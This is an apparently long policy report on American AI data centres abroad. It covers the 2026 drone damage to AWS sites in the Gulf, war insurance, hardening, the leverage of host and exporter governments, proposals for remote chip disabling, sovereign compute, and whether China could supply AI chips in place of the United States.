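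Capacity is a separate problem, because if two of three equal zones fail, the third would need to handle three times its normal load. AWS acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain was more than its regional and multi-zone services were built to withstand, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026).

### What customers could move

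A company with a recent backup in Europe could rent servers there, load the backup and start again. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Customers who had only spread their work across several zones in the UAE were following a standard recovery plan, but it failed.

AWS says most customers managed to move. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the whole region. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that the company said it had "exhausted every option" for data that nobody had moved by then.

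Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and many customers were trying to leave at once. Submarine cables were also at risk. Kahn reports that 17 pass through the Red Sea, where the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had renewed their threats, while Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Some customers also faced legal limits on moving data abroad. The UAE's central bank requires banks to keep their main record of customer data in the country, and a 2019 law keeps most health data there too, with some exceptions. A hospital could move to another cloud company in the UAE, but that company's data centres were within range of the same drones. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometres long, so no site there is far from the others.

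Governments can solve this problem before a war by allowing encrypted backups abroad. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. A Gulf state could make such an agreement with a country outside Iran's range.

### What an AI campus could lose

The Amazon sites were general cloud data centres. An attack on an AI campus would have different effects, depending on what the chips were doing.

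| Type of site | What stops at once | What can continue elsewhere | What is hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cloud | Banking, payments and business software | Services with remote backups | Data stored only at the site |
| AI inference | Answers to users' requests | Requests sent to other sites that have the weights and spare chips | Chips |
| AI training | The training run | The run, from its last saved copy, if a similar cluster is free | Chips |

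If an attack disabled a data centre, a developer that saved its training run every hour and sent the copies abroad would lose about an hour of progress. It might then wait months for a replacement cluster, because few companies have tens of thousands of connected chips idle. An inference site is easier to replace in part, because several smaller sites can share the load. But its users would notice the failure immediately, while a training run can stop for a week without the public knowing.

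AI campuses are also easy targets. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometres, and anyone with commercial satellite images can find a site that large. Much of the cooling and power equipment is outdoors. According to Kahn, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that an attacker could shut a data centre down completely by disabling part of its cooling equipment. Such damage would leave most of the chips intact, but replacing large chillers and transformers can take months.

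Concentrating data centres on one campus increases the capacity that could be lost in a single attack. Business Insider put data-centre capacity in the six Gulf monarchies at 2 gigawatts in March, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Stargate UAE alone would add 1 gigawatt. The entire 5-gigawatt campus it belongs to could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. An enemy could therefore also shut down much of the campus by attacking power stations and transmission lines.

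A rack of 72 GB300 chips can cost $6 million. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, worth roughly $8.3 billion excluding buildings, cooling and the wider network. By common estimates, a long-range attack drone of the kind Iran uses costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Insurance

Ordinary commercial insurance policies exclude war damage. Amazon gave customers about $150 million in credits after the strikes, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, which draws on Forbes. AWS had $42.2 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the credits were less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue. A smaller company with most of its chips at one damaged site might not survive.

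Owners can buy separate war insurance, but its price rose sharply. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said $100 million of cover cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April, 20 times as much (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*).

The new price is 5 percent of the insured value each year. If insurers had no other costs and expected only total losses, they would break even when one insured property in 20 was destroyed each year. They also have to allow for several claims at once, because a war can damage many properties together, just as it can disable several backup zones.

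The availability of insurance may matter more than its price. Before the war, a data-centre developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for one property, but by April Peiser thought the most Aon could arrange was about $100 million. That is just over 1 percent of the value of the $8.3 billion of chips in the example above. Cover can also fall short outside war zones. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may be uninsured.

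Banks normally want insurance on the property that secures a loan. If insurance is unavailable, the owner or a government has to bear the financial risk. The UAE's state investment funds can probably afford to do that for a $30 billion project, which gives them an advantage over private developers in the Gulf.

### Hardening and air defence

The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after the first attacks. Reuters reported in September that officials were considering blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, underground buildings, interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains in the north and northeast of the country. Those mountains are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders would have less warning of an attack.

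Nobody has published a price for this work, and Reuters could not determine how it would affect costs or timing. Conventional security is cheap by comparison. Moneywise cites estimates of $12 million per megawatt for a building without its computers, and up to 5 percent more for advanced security. At those rates, a 200-megawatt building would cost $2.4 billion, and advanced security would add up to $120 million. Much of this security is meant to keep out people on foot or in vehicles.

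An underground data centre must still release its heat into the air or water outside. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt site must get rid of roughly 200 megawatts. Engineers can protect pipes and spread out the cooling equipment, but they cannot bury all of it. The best reason to pay for concrete may be that it could save the expensive chips, even if the site had to shut down for weeks.

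Air defence that stops most drones can still let some through. If 40 drones attack and each has a 95 percent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent. With a 99 percent interception rate, that chance is still 33 percent. A single drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, but the March strikes showed how much disruption fire, water and a power cut can cause.

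Interceptors are also scarce, and the most capable ones cost millions of dollars each. A government under attack has to choose between protecting data centres and protecting cities, airports and desalination plants. Guns and interceptor drones are cheaper and help against slow drones, but not against ballistic missiles. Jamming works on drones that rely on satellite navigation or a radio link, but less well on those that can find their target without either.

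Spreading the campus over several sites limits what one attack can destroy. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE seems likely to do this with all capacity beyond the first gigawatt. A 1-gigawatt site would still have more than three times the power that xAI's Colossus had in early 2025, so the country could disperse its chips and still do large training runs. However, it would need more guards, transmission lines and air defences.

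### What investors and governments did next

OpenAI paused plans to lease a data centre in the UAE after the damage to similar sites, according to *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's account of a Financial Times report. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reported that nobody had signed a lease and that OpenAI was supposed to take 20 percent of the campus. That share is 1 gigawatt, the size of the whole first phase.

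OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE, and G42 said work on the campus was going as planned. Construction continued, but the buildings may stand partly empty if they lack tenants. Public evidence does not show how much of the delay came from the war rather than from chip licences or ordinary bargaining over rent.

Amazon is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. It says it will support customers in Bahrain in the long term, but it has not promised to rebuild there by any date.

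Analysts disagree about what Iran achieved. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and failed. The completed buildings support this view, but OpenAI's pause counts against it. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, argues that Gulf states expected American-led projects to protect them, but that the projects made them targets. Iran also attacked airports, hotels and oil facilities, so it would have attacked the Gulf even without data centres there. But the IRGC's statements suggest that American ownership and military customers influenced which buildings it chose.

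The United States has moved closer to the UAE since the strikes, and in July it eased the UAE's access to chips, but it has not publicly committed to defending the data centres. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Guardian that building more in the region might mean "missile defense on data centers", but he did not say who should provide it.

The United States has made stronger written commitments to other Gulf states. An executive order of October 2025 treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to the United States. A 2023 agreement with Bahrain commits the two governments to meet and consider a response if another country attacks Bahrain. Neither text mentions data centres, and the agreement with Bahrain did not prevent the attacks there. American forces at Al Dhafra air base in the UAE might shoot down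 drones heading for the nearby campus to protect themselves, but the base also gives Iran a reason to fire at the area.

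## Who holds power over a foreign data centre once it is built

Most disputes over a foreign data centre will involve lawyers and officials rather than armed attacks. The host government controls the land, the courts and usually the electricity, while the exporting government controls the supply of new chips. The balance of power between them changes as the hardware ages.

### The host's means of pressure

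A court in the host country can order the operator to hand over a customer's data or close an account, and can fine the company or jail local staff if it refuses. Brookings points out that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always fit American interests, so the problem extends beyond the Gulf. But the operator can only hand over what it can access, which may not include readable model weights if the developer keeps the encryption keys in its home country.

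A host government can also apply milder pressure through taxes and permits. India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, but a later government could shorten it. Permits matter most while a campus is still growing. In the same researchers' model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, so an official who holds up a project's second phase can cost the operator as much as a heavy tax would.

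In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority, which is one reason the country builds so quickly. They could withdraw that priority in a dispute. Countries other than the host may also have some influence over the power supply. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) identifies 147 power plants in Southeast Asia, with about 34 gigawatts of capacity, that Chinese companies own wholly or partly. None are in Johor or Thailand, but in some months Thailand imports nearly a quarter of its electricity from Laos, where a Chinese company reportedly runs the main transmission system. A stake in a power plant is poorly suited to targeting one data centre, because the grid mixes power from many plants and a cut would also affect everyone else on it.

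The host may also own part of the project. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle could end up negotiating with Sheikh Tahnoun both as their landlord, through G42, and as a government official.

Gulf funds have also invested in AI companies. MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. These minority stakes do not let the investors direct the companies, but they carry more influence if a company expects to need more money. In a 2025 staff memo obtained by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of later investment could give Gulf investors some "soft power". The investments also give the US government leverage over the investors, because it can freeze foreign assets in the United States.

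Seizure is the most drastic step, and it can happen even in countries with strong courts. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, under a 1952 law. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which the company still needed to package most of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

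### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained such conflicts in general terms as an "obsolescing bargain". A mining company that has not yet chosen a country can go elsewhere, so governments offer it good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets at this stage as hostages. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions and eventually take the business.

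Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

The theory works less well outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power explained how governments and companies divided the gains, but that it did not shift steadily towards the host country. Power could shift steadily to the host where the technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to the company's international network. Where technology kept changing, power shifted very slowly, and the company's position could even improve.

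A data centre's building and power lines fit Vernon's account, since nobody can move them. The chips and servers, which make up most of the cost, fit Kobrin's much better. Copper from a seized mine sells as well as anyone else's, but a government that seizes a data centre will be running outdated chips within a few years, once competitors have replaced theirs.

Collins and Bronk reach a similar conclusion by comparing the American hyperscalers to the Seven Sisters, the Western companies that dominated the oil industry until the early 1970s. Oil-producing states could expel the Sisters because the oil was in their territory. The hyperscalers would be harder to expel, since they and their American suppliers control the chips. They see two plausible exceptions: China could develop competitive AI chips, or it could conquer Taiwan and cut American companies off from TSMC. Only the first would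 give host countries another chip supplier.

The exporter's position is strongest when a site is waiting for its next generation of chips and weakest just after a large delivery. A host that meant to break its promises would do best to wait for such a delivery, so exporters have good reason to ship in stages.

Vernon also assumed that the foreign company had paid for the investment. Microsoft fits this assumption, having committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Stargate UAE fits less well because G42 is putting up the buildings, so much of the sunk money belongs to the host. The buildings are worth little without American chips and tenants, and new tenants could be hard to find. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, reports that leading American developers have committed most of their training compute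 through 2027 to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom.

### The exporter's means of pressure

BIS can refuse a site's next export licence, and it can suspend or revoke one it has already issued. Neither step stops chips that are already running, but either one stops the site from expanding and may also cut off support, because software and spare parts for controlled chips can need licences too.

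| Measure | Does it exist? | Effect on a running site |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or revoking chip licences | Yes | None at first |
| Withholding repairs, parts and software updates | Yes | Slow decline |
| Closing accounts or withdrawing AI models | Yes, where an American company runs the site or the model | Immediate loss of service, but the chips still work |
| Making buyers report where chips are | Partly, as a condition Nvidia sets for some cloud companies | None by itself |
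| Disabling chips remotely | Proposed | The chips would stop |

Russia's airlines show that equipment can keep working for years without the maker's help. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it kept more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts. Russian airlines stripped some planes for spares, bought parts through middlemen and were still flying many of the aircraft years later.

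AI chips break down fairly often. Meta reported 148 faulty chips and 72 memory faults among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, an annual rate of about 9 percent. A restart fixes some faults, and engineers could repair others with parts from dead servers. A cluster without official support would shrink, but might remain useful until it was obsolete.

American companies can withdraw their models much faster. OpenAI chose to begin blocking access to its services from China in July 2024, and Anthropic chose to stop selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. A country that relied on either company's models for government work would need a substitute the day it lost access. Running the model in a local data centre helps only until the model is out of date.

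Governments do not always use the power they have. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* observes that Saudi Arabia has so far avoided a break with Chinese suppliers like the one Microsoft required of G42, and asks whether the size of its relationship with the United States makes such demands harder to make. An article in War on the Rocks calls American leverage in the Gulf fragile because it depends on conditions that someone has to enforce.

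### Disabling chips remotely

A manufacturer could build a chip that shuts down when it receives a signed command, but a host could defeat this by disconnecting the site before the command arrived. Expiring licences would avoid that weakness. Under a scheme that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024, the chip would need a signed licence for each fixed amount of computing, and would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. If each licence lasted a month, a host that disconnected the site would have at most a month's use of the chips, unless its engineers could break the protection. However, a bug, or a hacker at the office that issues the licences, could also stop honest customers' chips.

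David Reber's 2025 article for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe function. He compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car. He also lists uses of Nvidia's chips that nobody would want to interrupt, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A rule limited to large data centres could exclude most of these uses, but his warning that a kill switch creates a single point of failure would still apply.

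Nvidia has since become stricter about the location of its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that neoclouds outside the United States must use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. Nvidia has said the software can read data from chips but cannot control them.

Chinese officials have alleged that American chips already contain back doors, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip in 2025, it said American experts had called remote-shutdown technology mature. The regulator published no evidence of a shutdown switch in any chip. But even a buyer who doubts the allegation could worry about what a future American law might require.

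No law requires AI chips to have a remote kill switch. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, left room for later measures that could include one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which calls for a mechanism to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, not to turn it off. A separate bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, rather than a chip, in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

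### What a seized campus would be worth

A host government that seized a 1-gigawatt campus at the end of 2026 would take about 500,000 GB300s, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents, assuming each chip uses 2 kilowatts.

Epoch AI estimates that sales of compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world's total stock is roughly five times the latest quarter's sales. The stock of 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 therefore implies sales of about 3 million in the last quarter of 2025, rising to nearly 8 million in the last quarter of 2026. The seized campus would then equal about two weeks of world sales. If growth continued at the same rate for three more years, quarterly sales would be about 16 times larger (2.5³), and the campus would equal about one day of sales by the end of 2029.

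Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Even if sales only doubled each year, the campus would equal just two days of sales by 2029.

The campus would be much more valuable in the first months. It could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations by running for 90 days at 35 percent of its peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, so the host would have enough compute for roughly 14 such runs. Few organisations could use it that well. The American operator would have closed every account and wiped what it could, many of the foreign engineers would have left, and local staff might need weeks to get the machines running again.

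Even without training a model, the host could run free models for its own army or police, or rent the chips to Chinese developers. The campus would add about 45 percent to Zakaria's estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies can use. A site with about 3 percent of the world's compute could therefore matter a great deal to the rivalry between the US and China, at least for a year or so. If the operator failed to wipe the servers in time, the host might also get model weights.

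Renting out the campus lawfully would pay better than seizing it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a gigawatt site would earn about $2 billion a month. Few customers outside China would risk American sanctions to rent seized chips, and the host could not expect Nvidia to replace them. Seizure would make sense mainly for a government that had already decided to break with Washington, or for new rulers who had just taken power.

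### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Governments that don't want to depend on foreigners often call for "sovereign compute", meaning chips they can use without another country's permission. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests how close countries have come to this by looking at who operates their data centres.

In mid-2024 the team asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about sovereign compute projects for each of 193 countries. They checked the results by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some built and some only planned, with a reported value of $360 billion. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common, but the state owned at least part of nearly every supercomputer.

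| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of the sites, but these are expensive ones that account for nearly half of the total value. Local companies operate sites worth between 11 and 47 percent of the total, depending on how many of the unidentified operators are local. Even local operators usually depend on American hardware. Every AI project that disclosed its processors had chips designed in the United States.

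A state may legally regulate its own companies abroad as well as everyone on its own territory. Richardson and colleagues combined both to estimate the share of the world's data-centre capacity over which the United States could claim some authority. They took an outside estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent to account for American companies abroad, which gives a total of 76 percent.

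That figure is rough. It is based on announced investment, which is a poor measure of computing power, and some of the projects may never be built. Chinese sites are underreported, and the data stop before the large Gulf deals of 2025. For AI chips, the American share may be higher. It is about 82 percent if the same calculation is done using Epoch AI's customs data, with American companies running 56 percent of the compute outside the United States and China.

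A legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control of it. An American order to a company in Frankfurt may conflict with German law, and the company then has to decide which government to obey. Still, the figures suggest that a country does not gain sovereign compute just by having a data centre built on its soil. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa come closer to it than most, each with more than $10 billion of projects in which the researchers found no American or Chinese operator.

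### The fear of being cut off

Europeans worry that the US government can read their data. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever the servers are. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

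They also worry that Washington could switch off their services. The United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

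Sanctions imposed outside the US can also lead to a cut-off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The speed of the suspension supports the European fears, but the reversal shows that a host country with a large market and working courts can resist a cut-off.

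Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could continue running it. The backups would keep existing services going for a while, but they would not supply new chips. Other arrangements give the operator more independence from the United States. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France with its own staff. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has European managers and separate systems, but Amazon still owns it, so American courts have a stronger claim over it than over S3NS.

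The European Union also wants large AI sites of its own, called gigafactories, with around 100,000 AI chips each. Construction had not begun by June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The sites will probably run on Nvidia's chips, so they would protect Europe if a cloud company closed an account, but not if the United States refused to license the next generation of chips.

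Gulf states have less protection because they have no equivalent of ASML to threaten retaliation with. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues that their plans depend on American technology while their own companies remain far from the frontier.

### Data embassies

A data embassy protects a government's data from the country that houses it. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017 with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of state records as a safeguard against war. Luxembourg promised that its officials would not enter the Estonian server space without permission and that its courts could not order a search or seizure there. The Vienna Convention gives ordinary embassies similar protection, but it does not clearly cover a room full of servers, so the two governments wrote their own agreement.

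Gulf states have offered this kind of protection to attract customers. A 2018 Bahraini law allows foreign customers' data in the country's data centres to remain under the law of the customers' home countries. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would go further. A foreign government could agree with the Saudi government to have an entire data centre in the kingdom governed by its own law. A company could also run a data centre in which several foreign customers kept the legal protection of their own countries.

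Such an agreement would help an American AI developer by removing the risk of a lawful demand from a Saudi court. It would do little in a serious crisis, because a government willing to seize a campus would also be willing to break a treaty, and the site would still depend on local electricity. It also could not stop an attack like the one that affected Amazon's customers in Bahrain. A data embassy on an American company's cloud would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

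### Could host countries form an OPEC for compute?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a group of host countries could gain something like OPEC's power over oil. They think even less than 10% of world compute would be enough to do real harm, if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline.

The 1973 oil shock supports the claim about small shares. Late that year Arab producers cut world output by roughly 7 percent, and the price rose about fourfold within months. AI users might be more exposed than oil buyers in the short run, because countries can stockpile oil but not answers from an AI model. Chips are also scarce, so customers who lost access to a Gulf site could not easily rent the same capacity elsewhere.

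The effect would probably fade faster than that of an oil shock. A stock of compute that grows 2.5-fold a year adds 5 percent in about three weeks. Recovery would take longer than that because the new chips already have buyers and need buildings with power, but a bloc that stopped receiving chips would lose its importance within a few years. Unused chip time also can't be sold later, as withheld oil can. A gigawatt campus that sat idle would lose about $2 billion a month.

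Oil states also owned the oil they withheld, whereas American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, including many of the chips in host countries. Less than a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and much of that is in places such as Japan and Europe, which are unlikely to join an embargo against the United States. The remaining hosts compete with one another for chips, and the United States could offer the next shipment to whichever host left the embargo first.

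## How the benefits of building with allies are weighed against the risks

American companies build abroad despite these risks partly because building at home has become difficult. Connecting a new power source to the US grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Companies can avoid the wait by running gas turbines on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Transformers are scarce too. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that imports met 71 percent of American demand for large ones in 2023, and that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the delays.

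Many Americans also don't want a data centre near them. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed building one in their area, and an Annenberg poll in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Among Republicans, 54 percent were opposed. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), anger over data centres and electricity prices helped the Democrats in the November 2026 midterms. That month, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House.

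Foreign partners can supply money as well as power. The biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and Gulf wealth funds can pay for buildings that these companies would otherwise have to finance. But the Gulf is also seeking outside money. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

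Some customers need chips in their own country, usually because of data laws. This is a good reason to build in many countries, but a weaker reason to build a huge campus in one. A data centre in Abu Dhabi doesn't help an Indian payments company that has to keep its records in India.

The diplomatic argument is that countries will use Chinese technology if they cannot get American technology. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that American compute abroad can reduce China's influence and draw undecided countries closer to the United States. She also warns that controls alone may push friendly governments to look for other suppliers. She therefore proposes both protecting and promoting American technology, by keeping the most powerful clusters in the United States or with its closest allies and supplying less powerful ones to partners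 elsewhere.

### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Under the program, companies form a consortium and offer every layer of the technology, from chips and data to models, security and applications. The department wants the next generation of AI infrastructure worldwide to use American technology and follow American standards and values.

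The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion before applications opened in April. By the end of June the department had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 consortia and started calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

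According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the chosen consortia get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for government financing. From November 30, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper, doubt that the programme will change much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they urge the administration to use it as a foreign policy tool rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The selection of Salesforce, an American software company, illustrates their concern, because its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would achieve more if it won over a government that was about to choose a Chinese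 supplier, but the number of consortia doesn't show whether that has happened.

Pax Silica, a partnership the US State Department began in December 2025, covers the AI supply chain, including minerals, chip factories and data centres. By June 2026 more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and the Netherlands, which had recently signed, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reported that the European Commission signed for the European Union the same month. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among the partners, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

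In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting these supply chains. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its funding is modest and partly undecided. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about who will pay for and monitor them.

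Single deals with governments are much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in November that the United States would allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). At $6 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, $20 billion would buy about 240,000 chips, or 600,000 H100-equivalents.

On November 20, however, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he had not yet told his own officials, gave no details and singled out a project in Finland that he would not allow. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (MEED, 2026) describes the threat as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf.

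A tax on American companies alone would make little sense as a security measure. BIS gives those companies easier access to chips in risky countries because American courts have jurisdiction over them. If Microsoft and Oracle had to pay the tax but G42 and Humain did not, foreign companies would operate more of the data centres abroad. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

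### Would China fill the gap?

China does not have enough AI chips to supply the largest data centres if the United States refuses to, although supporters of exports often argue that a refused American sale becomes a Chinese one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. American companies design the chips counted as American, but Taiwan makes most of them. China's share is falling because American production is growing faster.

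At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, the world will buy roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's output for the year would be two percent of that, or 400,000, which would fill about a third of a gigawatt site such as Stargate UAE, which could hold about 1.25 million. Zakaria's estimate of all the Chinese-made chips available to Chinese companies is higher, at about 900,000, but still too few to fill the site.

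China also needs its chips at home. Its companies have smuggled in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and rented perhaps a million more abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough of their own. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China.

China's known attempts to export AI chips in 2025 were small. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but the government retracted the statement a day later. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but only in the low thousands. Trump said at a press conference that the United States was ten years ahead of China in chipmaking (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). He may have been exaggerating,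 but if he was even roughly right, China could not replace American chips abroad soon.

The argument works better for small buyers. A few thousand Huawei chips could run AI services for a small country's ministries, and China might accept having fewer chips at home to gain influence there. China can also gain users without exporting any hardware, because its companies release capable models that anyone can download and run on Nvidia chips. The complete packages in the AI Exports Program are partly a response to this, since a country that buys American chips on their own may still choose a Chinese model.

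The outcome over ten years is much less certain. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. If its factories produce surplus chips, countries that the United States refused to supply in 2026 may be the first to buy them. This is a reason to supply partners with enough chips to keep them as customers, but that doesn't require approving every order.

### Do exports cost anything at home?

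The GAIN AI Act was a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that it never deprives American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. That claim is hard to accept when the factories are already running at full capacity, because Nvidia cannot quickly make more chips for American companies to replace those it sells to buyers such as G42.

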